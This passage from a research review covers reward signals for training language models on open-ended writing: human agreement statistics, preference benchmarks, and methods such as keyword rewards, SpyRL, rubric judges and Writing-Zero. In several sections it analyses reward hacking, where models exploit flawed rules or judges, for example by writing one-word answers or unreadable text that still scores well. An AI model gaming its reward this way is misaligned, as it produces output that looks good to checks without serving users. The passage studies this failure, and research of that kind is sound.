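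Agreement is lower when experts judge specific qualities of single stories. In a 2024 study, ten experts applied a set of pass/fail tests of story craft to 48 stories, with three experts per story. Researchers often measure such agreement with kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

where $A$ is the share of verdicts on which two judges agree and $C$ is the share expected by chance. The average was 0.41, according to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey. If half the stories pass a test, a kappa of 0.41 means that two experts agree about 70% of the time. Using one expert's verdicts as labels for another expert's taste would then give a $J$ of only 0.41.

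*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports agreement by test, with a kappa of 0.66 for theme, 0.44 for voice and 0.27 for coherence. Agreement was lower for coherence than for theme, even though coherence sounds more objective. Agreement was also modest in other kinds of writing. Seven joke writers rating the funniness of 80 texts reached 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, and seven experts rating the quality of arguments reached at most 0.22.

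Other studies found much higher agreement. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing scored texts by nine language models. Two people scored each text, and their kappa was 0.71. The survey also reports an alpha of 0.72 for ratings of psychological depth in stories. Agreement may differ partly because some studies include a wider range of quality. Judges who see both excellent and terrible texts will agree on most of them, even if they cannot agree on how to order the good ones.

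Averaging over more judges can compensate for disagreement. If one judge's ratings have reliability $R$, the average of $k$ judges has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

If we treat the 0.41 as the reliability of one expert's ratings, the combined ratings of three experts would have a reliability of about 0.68, and those of ten about 0.87. The tests therefore still separate groups of stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 2024 study found stories by language models three to ten times less likely to pass than stories by professional authors.

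But averaging doesn't always make ratings reliable. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* also lists ratings of how much empathy a story evoked, where even the averaged scores had a reliability of only 0.34. Averages also describe a typical reader, who may differ from the person who asked for the story.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. The raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Training a model on the majority label for such a pair would teach it that one answer is better when nearly as many people think the opposite.

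Scores from reward models and language-model judges also matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about the answers and when the answers were similar in quality. Part of the drop on similar answers is statistical. When the true differences are small, small errors can change the order, so even a good judge's scores would correlate less with people's ratings.

### Agreement on what a reply does and how it feels

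In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts rate 200 conversations in which a person in distress described a problem and another person offered support. The experts answered 21 questions drawn from three existing frameworks and a fourth that Kumar and colleagues introduced. Kappa between experts had a median of 0.58 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

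The experts agreed most on behaviour visible in the text. Kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice the reply gave and 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judging intentions and feelings can lead to guesswork, because neither appears in a transcript.

A program could approximate the visible behaviour, for example by counting questions, but a reply made up of ten questions would feel like an interrogation. The qualities that are easiest to agree on are each related to good support, but they make a poor criterion on their own.

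Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median kappa of 0.60. Crowdworkers did worse. This is encouraging for the use of models as judges, but several questions were about how a reply would make the other person feel, and both the experts' and the model's answers to those were guesses about someone else's feelings.

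### Predicting preferences once the obvious mistakes are gone

A program can check grammar, length, a sonnet's rhymes and, with a good source of facts, the date of a battle. If we could add enough of these checks to cover everything readers want, step 3 would be false.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of texts by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They first removed texts with serious errors in grammar, fact or following the prompt. Trained annotators then scored each remaining text from 0 to 3, mainly for originality and style. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

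People still had preferences after this filtering, and most automatic judges predicted them poorly. Four reward models that output only a score chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect objective errors.

The abstract contrasts these averages with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, but that figure comes from one model on the English pairs. Across all three models of this type and both languages, the average is about 65%. General-purpose models that reason at length did no better than others, so reasoning alone does not explain the high score.

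Several other details make the results less clear. Two unrelated reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying mistake. The swings between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%, are partly due to tiny groups. Both figures are for Chinese poetry and match 2 and 9 correct out of 11. The texts are also less closely matched in length than the paper implies, since the preferred English texts vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

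The labels also partly reflect chance. Even if three annotators each pick one of the two texts at random, at least two always agree, so the agreement rule only removes pairs with ties. The required score gap is a stronger filter. It is hard to say how far 54% is below human performance without knowing how often a fourth annotator would choose the same text.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) found in *LitBench* that models could predict preferences better. They paired human-written stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. To make the votes more comparable, they required the winner to have been posted later, so it had less time to collect votes, and balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time. On 2,480 test pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Reward models trained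 on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs of stories. The winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing stories felt dry. Grammatical errors and incoherence were not typical of the losing stories, so most of what a simple checker can detect would not have helped to pick the winner.

They then tried to make the readers' standard explicit by extracting features that people can interpret, such as introspection and shifts in tone, and combining them in a simple weighted sum. The sum predicted 61.2% of unseen pairs, compared with 78% for the full reward models. Even these features had to come from a neural network, because no ordinary program can count introspection. This is probably the most direct evidence for step 3. Readers share a standard that a model can partly learn, but much of it is lost when people try to write it down.

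Upvotes are an imperfect measure of that standard. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues note that social motives affect voting and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A model trained on their votes learns what this group tends to like.

Xia and colleagues used a harder format, in which a judge must pick the best of four stories and guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o reached 66.3%, and a reward model that they trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0%. Four of the eight existing reward models scored below 25%. The lowest scored 14.9%, and training on its scores would probably make stories worse. However, four language models voted on most of the labels before people verified them, so the test may favour judges that share those models' preferences.

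Professional opinion is hard to predict too. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It matched the screenwriter's choice both times for about 1,400 pairs, or roughly 35%. Random guesses would match both times for 25%. A reward model trained on the screenwriters' choices and on further pairs labelled by language models agreed with experts on 68% of 500 test pairs.

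| Test | Source of the preferences | Guessing | Best general-purpose model | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench (English) | Trained annotators | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| LitBench | Reddit votes | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| StoryAlign | Model votes and human checks | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Screenwriters' pairs | Professional screenwriters | 50% | Not tested on the same 500 pairs | 68% |

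These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Higher scores would strengthen the case for trained judges, but there would still be no rule that captures the readers' standard.

### Why self-generated text is especially hard to rank

In most of these tests, the two texts come from different authors or different models. A self-training loop compares several outputs of one model, which differ much less. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured similarity by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers drawn at random from the whole collection.

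Some similarity is inevitable when answers share a topic, but the models also repeated ideas. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. A developer forming preference pairs from such answers would often have to choose between two versions of the same metaphor.

In their last experiment, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Readers preferred the story picked as best only 56.4% of the time, although the reward model had matched Reddit votes on 78% of pairs of human-written stories. The GPT stories were more alike than the human-written ones, but they also came from authors unfamiliar to the reward model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop comes from similarity.

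### How a stand-in loses its value

Suppose a rule accepts every one-word answer but only 40% of proper answers, because a proper answer is likely to break a limit on repeated words. At the start, 1% of the model's answers are single words. If each round of training changes the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often it passes, the share of one-word answers after $k$ rounds is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.4^k}$$

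Improper answers make up 2.5% of the total after one round, 50% after five and 99% after ten. The rule hardly affects quality at first, but it eventually replaces nearly all the proper answers. This is a much simplified version of what happened when Goldstein and colleagues' model wrote "China" instead of a chapter of history.

The calculation also shows that a stand-in is less dangerous if the model learns to write proper answers that always pass, because they then earn the same reward as one-word answers and training stops favoring the latter. A rule is therefore safest when good outputs can easily satisfy it. "Write in the user's language" is easy to satisfy, but "never use a word more than four times" is hard to follow in a long text.

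Step 4 is therefore correct when a developer trains a model for a long time using only a rule. A rule that removes clear failures can still be useful if the developer applies it only once, or if something else judges the remaining outputs.

Some parts of open-ended tasks have criteria that a program can check. It can check that a sonnet has 14 lines and, with a pronunciation dictionary, test most of its rhymes. It can also compare the dates in a eulogy with a stored record. Checking every claim in a text is harder, and Wei notes that it may take longer than writing the text. Even a complete check would accept a eulogy that gets every date right but says little specific to the person.

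## What is used when no rule fits

To train a model to write better eulogies, developers still need labels that separate good eulogies from poor ones. No rule supplies these labels, so a person or a model has to judge quality at some point. Some methods collect these judgements before training and restructure the task so that a program can still mark the outputs. Others have a model judge the outputs during training.

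### Asking the model which of two answers is better

Zhang and colleagues' method, VMR-RLVR, turns about 20,000 preference pairs from existing datasets into questions with two options. The model reads the prompt and both answers in random order, works out which is better, and puts A or B in a box. A program adapted from Math-Verify compares the letter with the stored one.

A single letter is one of the easiest answers to match, so the program will rarely err. The stored letter records the annotators' judgement of quality. If they tended to prefer longer answers, the model is rewarded for preferring them too. A stored letter that most readers would dispute does the same harm as a wrong reference answer. Random guessing between the two letters also passes half the time.

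More importantly, the program marks only the model's judgements, not anything it would write for a user. Training the model to judge is meant to improve its writing too. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on these questions alone, its responses stayed very short, so they added a term, with a weight of 0.1, in which an ordinary reward model scores full answers to about 1,000 other prompts.

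With this term, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.47 after training with the reward model on about 20,000 prompts. Nearly half of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the scores were 39.41 and 28.78. For a 14-billion-parameter model that doesn't reason before answering, the lead was only 0.50 points, and the creative writing score was slightly lower.

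DPO on the same pairs raised the reasoning model's score only from 32.66 to 33.77, so the question format seems to help beyond what the labels alone provide. But the DPO run had no reward-model term, which may explain part of the difference.

### Looking for a reference's keywords

A developer can store a good answer and check new ones against it, instead of using a preference. Su and colleagues found that giving a model credit for words its answer shared with the stored one made it worse at mathematics. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to count only the words that matter.

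In their method, RLVRR, the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini writes the reference answers. It then lists the key points an answer should cover and picks keywords for each point, which make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the model's output. For key point $m$, let $a_m$ be the number of keyword matches in the output, $b_m$ the number in the reference, and $c_m$ the length of the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in both in the same order. With $M$ key points, the content score is

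$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{c_m}{\max(a_m,b_m)}$$

Suppose the reference explains why the sky is blue, and the keywords for one point are "sunlight", "scatters" and "blue", in that order. An answer that uses "blue" first, then "sunlight" and "scatters", has two keywords in the right order and scores 0.67 for that point. Repeating a keyword lowers the score, because the extra matches increase $a_m$. The answer "sunlight never scatters blue light" scores 1, even though it contradicts the reference.

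GPT-4o-mini also writes short Python checks for the style of the reference, such as its length and formatting. The reward is the average of the content and style scores. Jiang and colleagues say that the content score captures tone implicitly, but a list of keywords seems unlikely to do so.

They trained two base models from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of open-ended requests and instruction following.

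| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reward for overlapping word sequences (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward for the reference's probability (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Reward from a model judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward from a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
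| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR leads imitation with ten times the data by only 0.6 and 1.3 points, though the abstract describes the lead as substantial. Matching imitation with a tenth of the references is still useful, and the checks add just 0.71% to the computation needed with random rewards.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and selected what mattered in them, so the scores reflect its judgement of quality. An answer that improves on the reference scores no higher than a copy of it. None of the five benchmarks is devoted to creative writing, where keywords would probably work much less well. If the reference for a story about a lost dog is set on a ferry, a better story set in a railway station would lose most of its content score. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and take the best match for each key point. This allows some variation, but three stories cover few of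 the possible plots.

### Using the probability of the reference

Two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, do without a comparison of texts. The model writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, and the developer then measures how probable the model makes the stored answer $y^*$:

$$R(z)=p(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable receives a higher reward. The model's own wording of the answer does not affect the reward, so no program has to recognise that "one half" equals 1/2.

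The method works best when the reference is short and there is only one right answer. Jiang and colleagues note that its developers tested it on answers of about ten words. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer has a probability of 35%, and a 500-word answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Averaging over the words avoids such tiny numbers, but much of the average comes from ordinary words that would be predictable after almost any reasoning.

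Even a short reference is a problem if other answers are just as good. Suppose the dataset stores "Crumb" as the name for a bakery. Reasoning that leads towards "Rise and Shine" makes "Crumb" less probable and so earns less reward, though the owner might prefer "Rise and Shine". Zhang and colleagues therefore consider both methods unsuitable for creative writing. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, RLPR scored less than a point above plain imitation of the same references.

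### Finding the writer with the incomplete prompt

Keyword checks and probability rewards need a stored answer for every prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *From RLVR to RLSVR* by building a task whose answer the program chooses. Their method, SpyRL, adapts the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Five copies of a model write a story from the same prompt, but the program hides a fifth of the prompt from one copy, the spy. Each copy then reads all five stories and votes for the one most likely to have come from the incomplete prompt.

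The program can mark each vote exactly, and these marks train the model to identify the spy. The writers' rewards depend on how many votes their stories attract. If the spy gets $m_s$ votes, writer $j$ gets $m_j$, and the $n$ writers with the full prompt get $\bar m$ on average, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-\beta(m_s-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{n}(m_s-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m)$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. Suppose both equal 1, the spy gets three votes, and one of the four other writers gets two. Then $\bar m$ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The writer with two votes gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero.

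The exact check covers the voting, and the voters judge the stories. Wang and colleagues call the rewards verifiable, but a comment in their pseudocode describes the writers' rewards as "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

The method depends on votes going to bad stories. In 100 games, stories with more votes ranked lower when GPT-4o sorted them by quality. However, the game's design creates part of this association, because the spy gets less information than the other writers, which should tend to make its story both worse and easier to spot. A better test would compare votes and quality among only the four writers with the full prompt.

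Ten doctoral students ranked stories from four models without knowing which model wrote each story, and one student judged each prompt. On 200 prompts from a story-writing dataset, they ranked the SpyRL version of Qwen3-4B above the untrained version 80% of the time. They preferred SpyRL's stories most often for emotion (82.5%) and novelty (80%), and least often for consistency (64.5%). The game therefore does not seem to favour dull stories that repeat every detail of the prompt, even though these would look least suspicious.

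SpyRL also beat training with a 27-billion-parameter rubric judge in 59.3% of comparisons on the same dataset, and was nearly even with training that used GPT-4o as the rubric judge, at 48.9%. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, which may have favoured the model it had helped to train. The two external judges cost about $200 and $900.

The spy's contribution to better stories is less clear, because Wang and colleagues tested the game without a spy only on mathematics. The model trained that way scored 71.6% on a standard test, against 79.5% for the full method. Training on the game also does not always improve writing. When the players wrote and solved mathematics problems instead of writing stories, the resulting model won only 40.9% of creative-writing comparisons with the untrained model.

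### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

A more direct approach is to list what a good answer should do and have a language model check answers against the list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces such lists, called rubrics, to educational testing. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale. Others consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply mentions a treatment's side effects. In Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), a model judge reads the prompt, the output and the rubric, then returns a score between 0 and 1 that is used as the reward.

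*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) used this method to train Qwen3-4B to write stories. The judge's scores climbed almost to the maximum. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one levelled off early, at around 55% to 65%. The stories also repeated more phrases, and some contained stray words from other languages.

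A rubric score can differ from actual quality for two reasons. The judge may misapply a criterion, for example by accepting a muddled plot as a clear one. Or the rubric may leave out something readers care about, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. A more accurate judge would fix only the first problem.

An experiment by Motwani and colleagues suggests that training on an incomplete rubric can improve what the rubric covers while making the rest of a story worse. They trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Language models scored both, so some of the improvement on the criterion may be judge error.

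### Comparing outputs and adding criteria gradually

RcRL, the method Motwani and colleagues propose, uses a frozen copy of the untrained model as the judge. This could work because recognising a good story may be easier than writing one, although self-rewarding did worse than external checks in SkillWeave. When Qwen3-4B compared several of its own stories and picked the best, GPT-5.2 chose that story over a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. The advantage was larger for Qwen3-8B.

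For each prompt, the model in training writes eight stories. The judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, and a story's score on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/8. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so a rubric of 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt once all the criteria are in use.

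The table separates the two changes. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, and its consensus subset uses only criteria that several medical professionals have confirmed.

| Training | FictionBench win rate over untrained model | HealthBench gain | Gain on consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.26% | 7.53% |
| Whole rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | Not given | Not given |
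| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons (RcRL) | 73.9% | 14.60% | 25.38% |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | Not given | 13.52% | 10.52% |

For stories, most of the gain comes from comparing pairs. Introducing the criteria gradually adds another 4.3 points, but one FictionBench evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories, so its standard error is about seven points. For health answers, most of the gain comes from introducing the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so absolute scores are already reliable and comparisons add little.

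They also argue that comparisons resist reward hacking because the standard rises as the model improves. But GRPO's scores are already relative, so this can't be the whole explanation. They argue more convincingly that absolute scores stop separating stories once every story gets nearly full marks, whereas a judge comparing two stories still has to choose one.

The gradual rubric may matter more in long runs. Entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are, and more varied stories give the judge more to choose between. Entropy fell to 73% of its starting value with the fixed rubric and absolute scores, and to 83% within 300 steps when the judge compared pairs on the whole rubric. RcRL kept it at 93% and continued to improve past 1,000 steps.

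Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred RcRL's to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If they had to choose one story each time, that gives a kappa of about 0.53, somewhat above the 0.41 among experts who applied tests of story craft. This human comparison is the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on a model's judgments, which can be inconsistent. On another writing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred RcRL's texts in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower rubric score than the untrained model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

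Motwani and colleagues describe the method as needing no human annotations, but people still had to write the rubric, and they made much of the judgement about quality in doing so. The 13 health criteria came from HealthBench's rubrics, so the model trained on much the same qualities that the test measures. The gains on health questions might be smaller with criteria from another source.

### Using a rule to train the judge

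Rules can also help train the judge. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model reads two texts, writes criteria that suit the request, criticises both texts, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. A program then gives the model a reward of 1 if the text labelled as preferred has the higher score, and −1 if it has the lower one. The training data were about 10,000 pairs of mostly Chinese texts.

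The resulting judge picked the preferred text in only 57.5% of pairs of creative writing and 54.8% of pairs of everyday writing, such as messages to friends. A conventional reward model, which outputs only a score and had trained on about 200,000 pairs of all kinds, reached 64.7% and 62.8%. The judge's 57.5% accuracy on creative writing would correspond to a $J$ of 0.15 if its errors were random.

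Jia and colleagues then used each judge to train a 32-billion-parameter base model to write. With the pairwise judge, they picked one output per prompt at random as a temporary reference. An output received a reward of 1 if the judge scored it above the reference, and −1 otherwise. They skipped prompts where nearly all the outputs won or nearly all lost, because those results depend more on the quality of the reference than on that of the other outputs.

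The model trained with the less accurate judge wrote better, scoring 3.84 on an in-house test, compared with 2.83 for the model trained with the conventional reward model. Some of the second model's outputs became unreadable early in training, and its explanations of how well it had met the request were about seven times as long as the first model's. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts evidently doesn't predict how well it will judge texts from a model trained to score well with it. However, the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

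WritingBench, a public benchmark scored by a model, gave the model with the unreadable outputs 8.87 out of 10, the highest score in the comparison, and gave Writing-Zero 8.29. A high score for creative writing can therefore be the judge model's mistake. The in-house test avoided this mistake, but its scores also come from a reward model, which Jia and colleagues report agrees well with human judgments.

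People judged a related pair of models, both trained on example texts before reinforcement learning. On 166 prompts, the version trained with the pairwise judge won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120 against the version trained with the conventional reward model. That margin could easily be due to chance. Against the starting model, the pairwise-judge version won 47, lost 13 and tied 106, which is much stronger evidence that training helped.

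### What developers combine in practice

Developers of general-purpose models use several kinds of check at once. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 196 billion parameters, gives one of the more detailed accounts.

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, code and instruction following | Rules |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | A model that verifies answers |
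| Web search | A language model that scores whether the answer names the right entities |
| Research reports | A language model that applies a rubric |
| Other open-ended requests | A reward model that compares the response with a fixed reference response |

This division of tasks is close to SkillWeave's, but model-based checks cover more of the tasks. In a test over 450 training steps, using a model to verify technical answers gave results 2.0% better on average than using Math-Verify alone.

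For open-ended requests, the reward model reasons about a new response and the one it is compared with, then estimates how likely the new one is to win. StepFun lowers the estimate for long responses to keep responses from getting longer during training. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or mixed languages get no reward. Only some of these penalties could be simple rules, since recognising overconfidence takes judgement.

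StepFun also checks the reward model's reasoning. While the reward model learns from stored preferences, it receives less reward if a second model finds that it reached the right verdict through bad logic. Over 200 training steps, adding the second model improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

The rubric judge for research reports originally gave each criterion one of three verdicts: satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. "Partially satisfied" often did not match experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the three verdicts into pass or fail. Training then approached the experts' preferences faster.

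Open-ended requests are a large part of this training. Each round samples eight responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts and 16 responses to each of 256 reasoning prompts, for a total of 4,096 responses of each kind.

Later work has continued to refine the judges' criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues described using reinforcement learning, with rubrics they had aligned with human experts, to improve the text that research agents write.

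### Criteria that change as tasks arrive

A fixed rubric can become outdated as requests change, even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revise the criteria while the model is in use. They also update its harness, meaning the instructions, memory and tools around the model.

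For each task, the model writes a draft, and a second language model scores it on several criteria. A small program combines the scores and finds the weakest criterion. The model then revises the draft once to address that weakness. The user receives the revision only if it outscores the draft by a set margin, and the harness stores a general lesson from the revision for later tasks.

The criteria and the program that combines them form the verifier. To choose between possible verifiers, Xu and colleagues take a response and damage one property, for example by removing required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. A good verifier should score the original higher. If it does so with probability $p_j$ for damage of type $j$, then

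$$J_j=2p_j-1$$

which is zero for random choices, like the $J$ of a pass/fail verifier. Xu and colleagues choose the verifier whose lowest $J_j$ is highest. Suppose a verifier detects missing content and unsupported claims 95% of the time, but irrelevant material only 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 77%, yet its lowest $J_j$ is −0.2, and responses full of irrelevant material could get past it.

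At set points, the second language model proposes new verifiers based on the criteria that were often weakest in recent tasks. A new verifier replaces the current one only if it does better on its weakest type of damage, wins more comparisons than it loses on a separate set of pairs, and isn't much worse on any type.

This safeguard seems worthwhile. In two updates on a story-writing benchmark, the verifier in use had a lowest $J_j$ of −0.25 in one and −0.08 in the other, partly because ties count as failures. Both replacements reached 1, the highest possible value, and were better at choosing between real pairs of responses, by 10.2 and 4.7 points.

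Across six open-ended benchmarks, a large model judge preferred the method's answers to the tested model's unaided answers 59.00% of the time for an eight-billion-parameter model and 57.19% for a 27-billion-parameter one. Most of this benefit came from giving the model a specific criticism and one chance to act on it, and little came from changing the criteria. On the one benchmark where Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system, the full version scored 58.3%, a version with a fixed verifier 56.6%, and a version that never repaired the current draft 50.8%. The method also scored higher than versions of SpyRL and Rubrics as Rewards, but Xu and colleagues had adapted those to work without training, so the comparison provides little evidence about the originals.

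A mistaken verdict can do lasting harm because the same verifier finds the weakness, accepts the repair and decides whether the lesson enters the harness. The tests that select the verifier also depend on a judgement of quality, because they count the undamaged response as better. Few readers would object to that judgement when the damage is an unsupported claim. But 53% of the repairs on the story-writing benchmark concerned emotion, and some readers may prefer a story with less emotion.
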